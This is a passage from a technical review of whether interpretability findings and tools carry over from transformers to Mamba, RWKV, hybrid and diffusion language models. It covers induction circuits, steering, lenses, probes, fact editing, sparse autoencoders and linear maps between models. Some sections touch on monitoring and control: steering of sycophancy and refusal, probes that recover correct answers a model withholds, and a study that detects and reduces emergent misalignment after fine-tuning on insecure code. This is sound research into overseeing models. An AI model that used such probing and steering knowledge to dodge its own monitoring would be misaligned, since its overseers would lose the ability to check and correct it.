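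They changed the relevant key so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers and checked whether the right answer returned. If restoring the value's position brought the answer back, the first layer must have recorded the key there, as a previous-token head does. If only restoring the query's position did, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer. The table gives the percentage probability of the right answer for the widest version of four of the models. Based is a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, and DeltaNet is another alternative to the transformer.

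| Model | Original input | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Transformers and Based appeared to use induction, while Mamba and DeltaNet appeared to use what Arora and colleagues called direct retrieval, in which a single layer performs the whole task. This left open how the layer did so. Mamba could not learn the task if its convolution covered fewer than two tokens, so they intervened again inside the layer, on the convolution's output.

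In nine of the Mamba models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key. In "A 2 C 3", for example, it moved information about A to C, the token just after the value 2. One other model moved the key's information to the value itself, as a transformer does. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba performs induction, since it first links the key with its value and then uses that link to retrieve the value.

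Wang and colleagues also found the information at the token after the value in Mamba-130M. The two groups used different interventions, and one studied a model trained on ordinary text while the other studied small models trained on an artificial task. Because their results agree, the delay is unlikely to be a quirk of one trained model.

Arora and colleagues used the same method in both experiments. It missed induction when they applied it between layers, because Mamba completes both steps within a single layer. A method can therefore fail on a new architecture even when the structure is there. A researcher who had stopped after the first experiment would have reported that induction was not universal.

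A further experiment showed that the location can also depend on the task. In associative treecall, the related tokens belong to a tree-like grammar and need not be adjacent. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution by using two-layer induction, recording the key at the value in one layer and retrieving it in the next. Its accuracy was 93.4 percent, slightly higher than Based's. So Mamba can use the transformer's two-layer arrangement, but it usually does not when it has a convolution.

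All these models were small and the tasks artificial. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found a related two-step circuit in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, "gather" heads collect the information about an answer option at one token, and "aggregate" heads bring it to the end of the prompt. Some versions of Mamba have components that act as heads and form this circuit too, but each is weaker. They attend to the right tokens but also to neighbouring tokens they don't need. A stripped-down Llama 3.1 kept 98 percent of its score on a broad knowledge test with one aggregate head. Llamba, a Mamba-type model, needed two to keep 95 percent, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 percent. A researcher who removed one head at a time might therefore underestimate the circuit in the Mamba models.

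### Searching in both directions

Diffusion language models can use the text on both sides of a masked token. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained diffusion models and left-to-right transformers with the same architecture, data and training recipe. The models had one, two or three attention layers and no MLPs. The two types differed only in training objective and direction of attention, so the comparison is cleaner than one between models released by different teams.

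Each test sequence was 256 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. For each masked token, the researchers measured how much the repetition increased the log-probability of the right answer. In two-layer diffusion models the gain was 4.13 nats when the other copy came earlier and 4.07 when it came later, so the repetition multiplied the answer's probability by about 60 in both cases. One-layer models of both kinds scored close to zero.

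The diffusion circuit also links tokens with their neighbours and then searches for a match. But an ordinary induction head can search for the visible token A, whereas a diffusion model has to work out what belongs in a gap. Every masked position starts with the same vector, which gives no clue to the missing token. In "X ? Y", where the question mark is the masked token, the circuit works like this:

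1. A previous-token head records X at the masked position, and a next-token head records Y there. The same heads record the neighbours of every other token, including the answer in the other copy.
2. In the next layer, induction heads match the neighbours of the masked token with those of the answer, attend to the answer and copy it.

Analysis of the weights confirmed this account. The largest contribution to each induction head's attention came from matching information that the same neighbour head had written at both positions.

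Catruna and Radoi converted six models to a form without layer normalisation and examined them closely. Each had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head, and four or five induction heads in the following layer. This organisation was the same across seeds, although the positions of the heads within their layers varied. When one earlier passage matched the masked token's left neighbour and another matched its right neighbour, the models gave the two possible answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right neighbour, and removing the next-token head did the reverse.

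Reading in both directions did not make the diffusion models better at ordinary induction. Two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23 nats when they could see only the four tokens immediately to the left of the masked token, compared with 3.46 for the left-to-right transformer. They scored 4.39 when they could see four tokens on each side.

The models also learned to represent the share of tokens masked across the whole text, which a left-to-right model has no use for. After the first layer, a linear probe could estimate this share from any single position, explaining between 82 and 91 percent of its variation. Changing the corresponding direction made predictions more or less certain, so the models were using it. Someone looking only for circuits known from GPT-2 would have missed this feature.

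The study doesn't show whether large diffusion models use the same circuit on natural text. It also covers only diffusion models that mask tokens. Some other diffusion models replace tokens with random ones and might need a different circuit.

### Retraining a left-to-right model for diffusion

Developers can also make a diffusion model by retraining an existing left-to-right model, which costs less than starting from scratch. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models before and after this retraining: Qwen2.5, which became Dream, and Llama 2, which became DiffuLLaMA.

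They estimated which connections between components mattered most for a task and kept the top 1,000 in each model. Overlap is the share of connections on either list that appear on both. They also calculated the average layer of the important components. Indirect object identification and choosing a later year depend mainly on earlier text. Filling in a missing phrase and Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, depend on the whole sequence. In each cell, the figure for Qwen2.5 and Dream comes first.

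| Task | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 19.3% / 8.8% | 17.5 / 18.2 | 20.4 / 19.8 |
| Later year | 29.0% / 5.4% | 18.7 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.8% / 3.2% | 16.5 / 17.1 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 22.5% / 1.8% | 13.7 / 13.1 | 3.8 / 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises those for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this, since important components moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier for the Countdown and missing-phrase tasks but slightly later for the indirect-object task.

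The overlap figures are less clear. Between Qwen2.5 and Dream, overlap was higher on the missing-phrase task than on the indirect-object task, and between Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA it was under 9 percent on every task. "Largely preserves" therefore seems too strong for the individual connections, although the few that were preserved were important. On the indirect-object task, removing the shared connections reduced accuracy to 28 percent, while removing the same number of random unshared connections left it at 92 percent.

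Retraining also made single components less decisive. In the left-to-right models, a few components strongly favoured particular names or digits, while in the diffusion models, especially Dream, more components supported the answer, each more weakly. Methods that look for one decisive head would probably be less informative on the diffusion models.

Retraining changed the objective, the data and the way the models generate text together, so Kong and colleagues can't tell which change moved the circuits. They also analysed only examples that both versions of a model answered correctly, which was about a fifth of the examples for Countdown. Diffusion models trained from scratch might be organised differently, since they inherit no circuits.

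### Which part performs which step

Across these architectures, the model links B with its context and uses the link to find B later. The parts that do this vary:

| Model | What makes the link | Where the link is | What retrieves B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Previous-token head | At B | Induction head in a later layer |
| GPT-2's other mechanism | Head that copies the position of the first A | At the second A | Later head that attends one position further on |
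| Transformer with blended keys | The blended key | In B's key | Attention head in the same layer |
| Based | Short convolution | At B | Simplified attention in a later layer |
| Mamba | Short convolution | In the state, from the token after B | The state in the same layer |
| Mamba without convolution, on the tree task | The first layer's state | At B | The second layer |
| Diffusion transformer | Previous-token and next-token heads | At B and at the masked token | Induction heads in the next layer |

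The same algorithm recurs across architectures, but different components implement it. A description of the algorithm, such as "link neighbours, then search", is therefore more likely to carry over to a new architecture than a test for a particular attention pattern. To apply the description, researchers would have to check every component that moves information between tokens, including components inside a single layer.

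### Whether induction is a special case

Induction may recur because it is unusually simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that had to recall the label paired with an item. If its vectors have D dimensions, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64. They proved that under idealised conditions, including weights that start at zero, training can move these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of D. In experiments, three of the 19 were enough to form an induction head, which is probably fewer than most interesting behaviours need. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query find the matching label, and the third outputs that label.

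Induction is also very useful for predicting text. Names, phrases and whole sentences recur in most documents, so a model that can copy what came next last time will predict many tokens better. This is why the loss averaged over all kinds of text drops noticeably when induction heads form. Induction is even more useful in the artificial tasks, which a model can hardly solve any other way. At a coarse enough level of description, any model that recalls pairs must store them somehow and look them up, so finding those two steps in another architecture is not very surprising.

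However, models do not always learn induction. Two of the seven architectures that Arora and colleagues tested, H3 and BaseConv, largely failed at associative recall, and a third, Hyena, gave the right answer a probability of only 30 percent at its largest size. Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified model, the time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. An architecture therefore has to make the circuit easy enough to learn, even when the task strongly favours it. Some of the details that Mamba and transformers share also go beyond what the task requires. Both link A and B before A appears again, but GPT-2's other mechanism shows that this is not necessary.

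Induction helps a model predict text, which is a good reason to expect it in future language models. This reasoning doesn't support the same prediction for rarer or more complicated circuits. Small networks trained on group operations, for example, did not all learn the same solution. On Countdown, a task that requires planning, circuits also overlapped little after models were retrained for diffusion, even though the new models started from the old models' weights. Researchers have not yet traced a comparably complex circuit in separately trained models of all three architectures, so the evidence for universality across architectures is strongest for induction, which almost any language model would benefit from learning.

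## Existing methods applied to new architectures

The most direct test of portability is to run a method built for transformers on another architecture. Researchers have done this with steering, probes, fact editing, attention analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mainly on recurrent and diffusion language models. Most of these methods worked, but they had the same weaknesses as on transformers.

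### Steering, lenses and probes on recurrent models

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the broadest of the early tests, which applied three methods to two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset, was a good comparison for Mamba.

They first tested steering. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, they collected multiple-choice questions and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. They averaged the activations for answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added a multiple of the difference as the model ran. The method needed no adaptation. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected sycophancy or refusal in either model.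 The 7-billion-parameter RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently.

The results don't support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because everything they remember has to pass through a compact state. But the state did give the researchers a second place to intervene. They computed the same kind of difference from the state, and it could also steer the model. Steering both the state and the residual stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering one, though less than the sum of the two, probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state. The state also has to be changed only once. When they added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state just before its reply, the model wrote its story about a dog in French.

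The next method, the tuned lens, estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. It builds on the simpler logit lens, which passes the residual stream h from that layer straight to the output matrix W:

logit lens: LayerNorm(h)·W
tuned lens: LayerNorm(Ah + b)·W

The tuned lens learns a separate affine map, with matrix A and bias b, for each layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses tended to return the input token instead of a prediction. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which a transformer can also be designed to do.

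For the last test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions, then checked whether the probes could pick out the right answers to hard Bob questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over eleven kinds of question:

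| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

BTLM's contrast-pair scores average 0.71 across the eleven tasks, although the paper's summary reports 0.52, which would make Mamba look far better. Mamba's small lead disappeared in a related test, where a detector that used the probes' outputs to tell Bob questions from Alice questions scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM. On modular addition and squaring, the probes did no better than guessing in either model.

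Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". That is fair for the methods they chose, all of which read or change representations without identifying which components produced them. They did not test circuit analysis.

### Finding and editing facts in Mamba

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried methods that depend more on a transformer's parts. They compared Mamba with Pythia, both at 2.8 billion parameters.

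Activation patching carried over most easily. The researchers ran Mamba on "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with Pelé's name and replaced one activation with the saved one. The effect of that activation is

(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If the probability was 0.80 for Jordan, 0.05 for Pelé and 0.65 after patching, the effect would be 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

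Across 400 facts, two places in Mamba had large effects: the last token of the subject in early to middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same two places in GPT models. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the first place but not the second, whereas no component of Mamba showed such a clear difference between the two.

The researchers also tested whether a linear map could replace the model's steps from a subject to a related fact, such as from a person to their sport. The map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

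Editing facts took more work. Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. To make a model say that Emmanuel Macron is president of England, it finds the key for Macron and a value that produces the new answer, then makes the smallest kind of change to the matrix that links them:

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

In a transformer, W is the matrix that writes an MLP's result to the residual stream. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing three other matrices in every layer. The patching results suggested the matrix that controls Mamba's gate, whose role looked most like an MLP's, but edits there abruptly stopped working at some middle layers. Editing the matrix that writes the whole block's output worked best. Those edits mostly left related facts unchanged and still worked when the researchers reworded the question. The principle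 behind ROME therefore carried over to Mamba, although the best matrix to edit was not the one that seemed the closest counterpart to W.

Attention knock-out, which tests whether information flows from one token to another, only partly carried over to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can block attention between two tokens and leave everything else intact. In Mamba, the convolution, a non-linearity and the state mix the tokens together, and Sen Sharma and colleagues found no practical way to remove one token's contribution to another. They could only block a token's contribution to all later tokens at once, by replacing it with an average activation. The results resembled those from GPT models. But blocking a token also affected everything between it and the end of the prompt, so they could not establish whether the final token played the special role it does in transformers.

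Researchers have suggested that predicting text from left to right forces any model to recall facts in a similar pattern, because the model can recognise a subject only after reading its full name. They therefore expect future left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern. If they are right about the cause, diffusion language models, which use the text on both sides of a word, may recall facts differently.

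### Attention weights for a model without attention

Many transformer methods start from the attention weights, which Mamba lacks. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived a substitute. Leaving out the convolution and the gate, one channel of a Mamba layer updates its state h and produces an output y like this:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Starting from an empty state and writing out the third step gives

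y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

So the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the factor in front of each input serves as an attention weight. If every B and C were 1 and every A were 0.5, the third token's weights on the three inputs would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the tokens, so the weights change with the text, as they do in a transformer.

The substitute differs from real attention in ways that affect interpretation. Its weights need not sum to one. It also has about a thousand times as many matrices, because every channel has its own. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with three heads in a similar transformer, so researchers usually have to average the matrices. The weights also describe only the state, but the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach it. In Mamba's induction circuit, the state receives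 the pair A B at the token after B, so the weights would probably indicate a position one token too late. A search for previous-token heads might miss the convolution's contribution.

Ali and colleagues tested the substitute on image classifiers. They used it to produce heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that mattered to the classification, and checked how well these separated the object from its background. The figures are the percentages of pixels that the heatmaps placed on the correct side:

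| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the attention weights | 67.6 | 59.7 |
| Attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Attribution, which also uses gradients | 74.7 | 79.3 |

The attribution method, designed specifically for transformers, was the only one of the three to do worse on Mamba. Another test blacked out parts of the image in order of relevance. When it started with the most relevant parts, the results again favoured Mamba for the two simpler methods and the transformer for attribution. When it started with the least relevant, the transformer's heatmaps were better for all three methods. Ali and colleagues caution that these scores do not show which model is easier to explain, since Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches. The substitute is useful, but it doesn't make every attention-based method portable.

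### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

Interpretability methods may need changes to work on diffusion language models, even though these models usually keep the transformer's layers. A left-to-right model processes each token in a fixed context, whereas a diffusion model processes the whole text again at every step, with fewer tokens masked each time. Barez and colleagues point out that many studies judge a model's behaviour by its next token, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request. A diffusion model fills in several positions at once, so there may be no single token to examine.

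In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two left-to-right models for comparison. They found the usual method "not plug-and-play" and had to make two decisions that do not arise with left-to-right models. The first was whether to train an SAE on masked or visible positions, and they trained one of each for six layers of each diffusion model. The second was how to steer, and they added a feature's direction at each of 30 steps, either to all positions or only to those still masked.

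The SAEs reconstructed the diffusion models' activations well, and their features were interpretable in automated tests. Oddly, replacing the activations in an early layer with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss, which happened little or not at all in the left-to-right models. Researchers normally take a small rise in loss as a sign of a good SAE. A fall is not obviously better, because an SAE that changes the predictions is not reproducing the original computation exactly. Researchers may therefore need to interpret this standard check differently for diffusion models.

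Steering with SAE features often worked better in diffusion language models than in left-to-right models. The score is the increase in the desired concept plus a smaller term for fluency. In layer 23, the best SAE for Dream, a diffusion model, scored 0.24, and the one for Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model of the same size, scored 0.15. In layer 27 the scores were 0.38 and −0.02, but in layer 14 Qwen2.5 did better, with 0.14 against 0.11. Repeating the intervention at every denoising step may account for some of the diffusion models' advantage.

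Wang and colleagues also used SAEs to study the order in which the model fills in tokens, which is fixed in a left-to-right model. On school mathematics problems, Dream answered 8 percent correctly when it filled positions in random order, and 56 and 59 percent under two orders that started with the positions it was most confident about. In the two better orders, the features at masked positions changed more early on and then settled. Three orders are too few to show that this pattern explains the difference in accuracy, but it is worth following up.

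### Attention sinks that move

Attention analysis runs on diffusion models with almost no changes, but it can give very different results. In left-to-right transformers, many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the standard definition of a sink, a token that receives much more attention than the average token. Diffusion models had sinks too, but these received less attention and moved as the model filled in the text. In one example, a sink moved from around position 17 to position 34, then to 46. Dai and colleagues also found retrieval heads, mostly in the middle and deeper layers.

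Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether the sinks mattered by preventing tokens from attending to them. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that each model then solved:

| Model | Normal | Largest sink blocked | Ten largest blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (left to right) | 85 | 2 | 1 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 82 | 79 | 75 |
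| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 76 | 75 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B (diffusion) | 54 | 53 | 37 |

Part of this contrast may come from the procedure. Rulli and colleagues used the attention at the previous step to choose which sinks to block in the diffusion models, so they would have missed a sink that had just moved. This can't explain the whole contrast, because MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place and blocking them hardly affected the model either. Rulli and colleagues suggest that when a diffusion model loses a sink, it becomes less confident about the affected tokens and leaves them masked until later. The method from transformers could be applied to diffusion models, but the finding that a model depends on its sink did not hold there.

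Dai and colleagues also argue that the moving sinks make diffusion models better at using documents in the prompt. Adding such documents raised the average scores of two diffusion models by 19.5 points, compared with 8.5 points for two left-to-right models. But the models differ in many other ways, including their training, so this comparison can't show that the sinks are responsible.

### Architectures that developers are adopting

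Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* that transformers still dominate language processing. The main alternatives at large scale combine attention with recurrent layers. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. These hybrids are attractive because they need less memory. For a text of 256,000 tokens, Jamba-1.5 needs 9 gigabytes to store the data its attention layers reuse from earlier tokens, while a comparable transformer needs 80. Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi (2026) note in *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* that developers have trained another hybrid with hundreds of billions of parameters. It has seven layers of linear attention, which takes less compute, for each layer of ordinary attention. Diffusion models have reached 100 billion parameters. All the recurrent and diffusion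 models in the tests above had 8 billion or fewer.

The tests on recurrent models provide little direct evidence about hybrids. Paulo and colleagues left out one hybrid, StripedHyena, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent model. But in Babarytskyi and Babarytskyi's small hybrid, each recurrent layer replaces an attention layer, and the residual stream and MLPs are unchanged. Lenses, steering and SAEs should need little change in a hybrid of this kind, and the matrix that ROME usually edits would still be there. Searching for attention heads would be riskier, because in a model with Jamba's ratio it would cover only one layer in eight and miss any step of a circuit that the other seven perform.

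Mixture-of-experts layers, a less drastic change found in many current transformers, also make existing methods harder to apply. These layers replace each MLP with between eight and several hundred smaller ones and send each token to only a few of them. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation can change which experts later layers use, so researchers can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the information in the activation or because of the new route. The large number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to find.

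### What each method needs from a model

Whether a method carried over depended mostly on which parts of the model it uses.

| What the method needs | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only activations | Linear probes, SAEs, activation patching | Unchanged on Mamba; SAEs on diffusion models require a choice of positions |
| A residual stream | Logit lens, tuned lens, steering | Unchanged on Mamba and RWKV; on diffusion models, steering acts at every step |
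| Attention weights | Attention maps, sink analysis | Unchanged on diffusion models, but with new maps at every step; Mamba needs a substitute |
| A separate attention link between two tokens | Attention knock-out | Only a coarser version exists for Mamba |
| MLP layers | Rank-one fact editing | Mamba needs a different matrix |
| MLP neurons | Neuron catalogues | No close counterpart in Mamba |

The methods in the first two rows did best, which is encouraging because they include most of the tools for monitoring and controlling models. But every architecture tested kept the residual stream, which these methods rely on, so an architecture without one would be a much harder test. Paulo and colleagues point out that the lenses also depend on each layer normalising its input and adding its result to the stream. They are unsure whether the lenses make sense even for the original transformer, which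 normalised the stream after each addition.

A method can also run without errors and still mislead, as when patching between Mamba's layers missed the induction taking place inside one.

The published results may also be a favourable sample, because researchers who try a method on a new architecture and get nothing are less likely to write it up. Some choices within the studies favour success too. Paulo and colleagues reported the largest steering effect found in any layer, and Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings for their linear maps. They did the same for transformers, so these choices affect the comparison between architectures less than the absolute results. Belrose had helped to develop the tuned lens and the Alice-and-Bob test, and Bau had helped to develop ROME, so their results show how well the methods work when used by the people who know them best.

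### Whether a method should be independent of architecture

Some interpretability researchers doubt that it matters much whether methods transfer to new architectures. Nobody can write an ordinary program that speaks fluent English, and nobody fully understands how even GPT-2 does it. On this view, understanding the first such model is the hard part, and the second will be much easier. It might also be enough to understand one model at each level of capability, if developers could be persuaded to use that model.

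The work on Mamba gives this view some support. Within about four months of Mamba's release in December 2023, researchers had derived its attention-like weights and had located and edited facts stored in it, largely because they knew from transformers what to look for. But they were studying narrow behaviours that others had already studied in detail. Nobody has yet completely understood a first language model, so the claim about the second remains untested.

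Other researchers value methods that make no reference to architecture, because they think such methods are more likely to find the algorithm a model learned than details of how one design implements it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but weak evidence, since SAEs make no reference to architecture and yet also find features in untrained transformers. Some researchers also worry that the most capable future systems may not be language models of the present kind, in which case methods built closely around today's models would help less.

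The most pessimistic argument is that understanding how an algorithm runs on one system may not help much when it runs on another. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, can in principle run any computer program. But someone who understood how a program worked on that grid would have little advantage in debugging it on a laptop. Translating the knowledge takes skilled work, which someone must repeat for each new system. This argument partly fits the experience of Ali and colleagues, who had to redesign the attribution method even after showing that Mamba computes a form of attention. However, Mamba and transformers have far more in common than the Game of Life and a laptop. Both learn to predict the next token in similar text, and both pass information through a residual stream.

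In their surveys of the field, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) and Barez and colleagues both treat transfer between architectures as an open problem. Barez and colleagues do so even after reviewing several of these successes. They list basic questions about recurrent models that the transformer literature doesn't answer, including how the state stores and updates information, whether it uses superposition, and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

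## Fitted tools carried from one model to another

Researchers usually rebuild a probe or a labelled SAE dictionary for each new model. But if two models share enough structure, a simple map between their activations should let researchers reuse the old tool on the new model. Reusing tools would save effort. Trying it also tests universality, because the map can work only if the models have something in common.

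### A linear map between two residual streams

To fit such a map, researchers run both models on the same prompts and record the residual stream at the last token. Each prompt then gives a pair of vectors, one from the source model, which already has the tool, and one from the target model. Ridge regression finds the matrix W that best predicts the target's vectors from the source's, with a penalty λ that discourages large weights:

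W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The rows of X are the source model's vectors and the rows of Y are the target model's, each with its model's average subtracted. The prompts need no labels, and the two streams can have different widths. A direction d in the source corresponds to the direction dW in the target.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 11 transformers from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Using each model as a source for each of the others gave 110 pairs. They carried two tools that read information from activations:

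- **A correctness direction.** For each of 50 labelled multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences. On a new question, the tool picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along this direction.
- **A sentiment probe.** This is the difference between the average activations for 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

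A model can score much higher with a correctness direction than with its ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B got 34 percent right on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, when judged by the probabilities it gave the answers, and 78 percent with its own correctness direction. Armstrong and colleagues measured how much of this gain a direction carried over from another model recovered. A carried direction that reached 67 percent, for example, would have recovered (67 − 34)/(78 − 34), or 75 percent of the gain.

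The result depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. ARC is a set of school science questions. A negative figure means the carried direction did worse than the target model's unaided answers. The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC gain recovered | TruthfulQA gain recovered | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
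| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the tool's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Armstrong and colleagues also carried a refusal direction, which transferred well too when the map's prompts were suitable.

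Model family and size made little difference, except on ARC. Directions from the two smallest models transferred unreliably on that benchmark, because they barely improved those models' own answers or made them worse. Directions from every model with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86 percent or more of the gain.

These results are much better than those of Usama and Chang, whose correctness probe barely beat guessing on other models. But their probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly, not which answer was right.

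### Why the choice of prompts matters

The map recovered only 16 percent of the ARC gain, even though the ordinary questions used to fit it already included 600 from ARC. Those prompts had no answers, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. The fitting data therefore contained no examples of how activations differ between right and wrong answers.

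Armstrong and colleagues measure this problem with a coverage score, the share of a tool's length that survives the penalty in the regression:

c = ‖d(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX‖ / ‖d‖

Suppose the source's stream has two dimensions and the tool is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The squared values of the map's prompts sum to 99 along the first dimension, and the prompts don't vary along the second. If λ is 1, the regression keeps 99/(99 + 1) of the tool's first component and none of its second. That leaves (0.594, 0), so the coverage is 0.59. If extra prompts raise the sum along the second dimension to 99 as well, coverage rises to 0.99.

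They also proved that if two models correspond linearly on both the map's prompts and the tool's, the carried direction should differ from the target's own only because of the uncovered part. The angle θ between the two expected directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Adding prompts of the tool's own kind raised average coverage for TruthfulQA from 0.64 to 0.93. Even in the best case, with κ equal to 1, the first figure allows an angle of 50 degrees, while the second allows only 22.

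Across thousands of runs with different maps, higher coverage was associated with better recovery. The rank correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Researchers can calculate coverage without labels from the target, so they can use it to identify unsuitable maps. It is less useful for choosing between source models, because for a given map it mostly didn't predict which pairs would perform best.

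Coverage also explains why maps between models failed on new subjects in an earlier study. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on one subject at a time and measured how much of the variation in the target's activations each map predicted. The average R² was 0.48 on new prompts from the same subject but −1.94 on the other eight subjects, which is worse than always predicting the target's average activations. A single map fitted on all nine subjects scored 0.47, so the models correspond in each of them, but a map fitted on eight scored −0.62 on the ninth.

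### The source model as a labeller

The formula for W shows how little the two models need to have in common. The carried direction can be written as

dW = [d(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ]Y

For a given λ, the part in brackets depends only on the source and contains one number per prompt. The carried direction is therefore a sum of the target's activations, weighted by these numbers. For the sentiment probe, the weights measure how positive each review is in the source model's representation. In effect, the regression uses labels from the source to build a new probe for the target.

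If a carried probe works, the target model also represents the distinction along some direction. The target may still compute the distinction differently or not use it, and the rest of the two residual streams may not match. A probe can work despite these differences, which makes its success weaker evidence for shared mechanisms but is encouraging for portability. A transformer could label prompts for a state-space model in the same way, if the state-space model represents the property as a direction.

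### When a random direction works as well

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got much worse results when using directions carried over from another model to change behaviour. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also starts to behave badly on unrelated tasks. Syed measured this narrowly, by counting how many of 115 prompts on other topics produced answers with code or references to insecure programming.

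For each model, Syed found the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original versions, then subtracted that direction as the fine-tuned model ran. This reduced the number of affected answers by between 21 and 51. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length changed the count by at most two, so the effect was specific to the direction.

Syed then used ridge regression to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of affected answers by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction, and Syed concludes that the effects were not specific to the carried directions.

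The length of the carried directions may explain this. In Qwen, random directions had almost no effect when they were as long as Qwen's own direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the one carried from Gemma. The carried direction was therefore probably much longer, and a change of that size may disrupt the model whichever way it points. Shortening it to the length of Qwen's own direction would show whether it has an effect that random directions of that length lack. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, so poor coverage may also have contributed.

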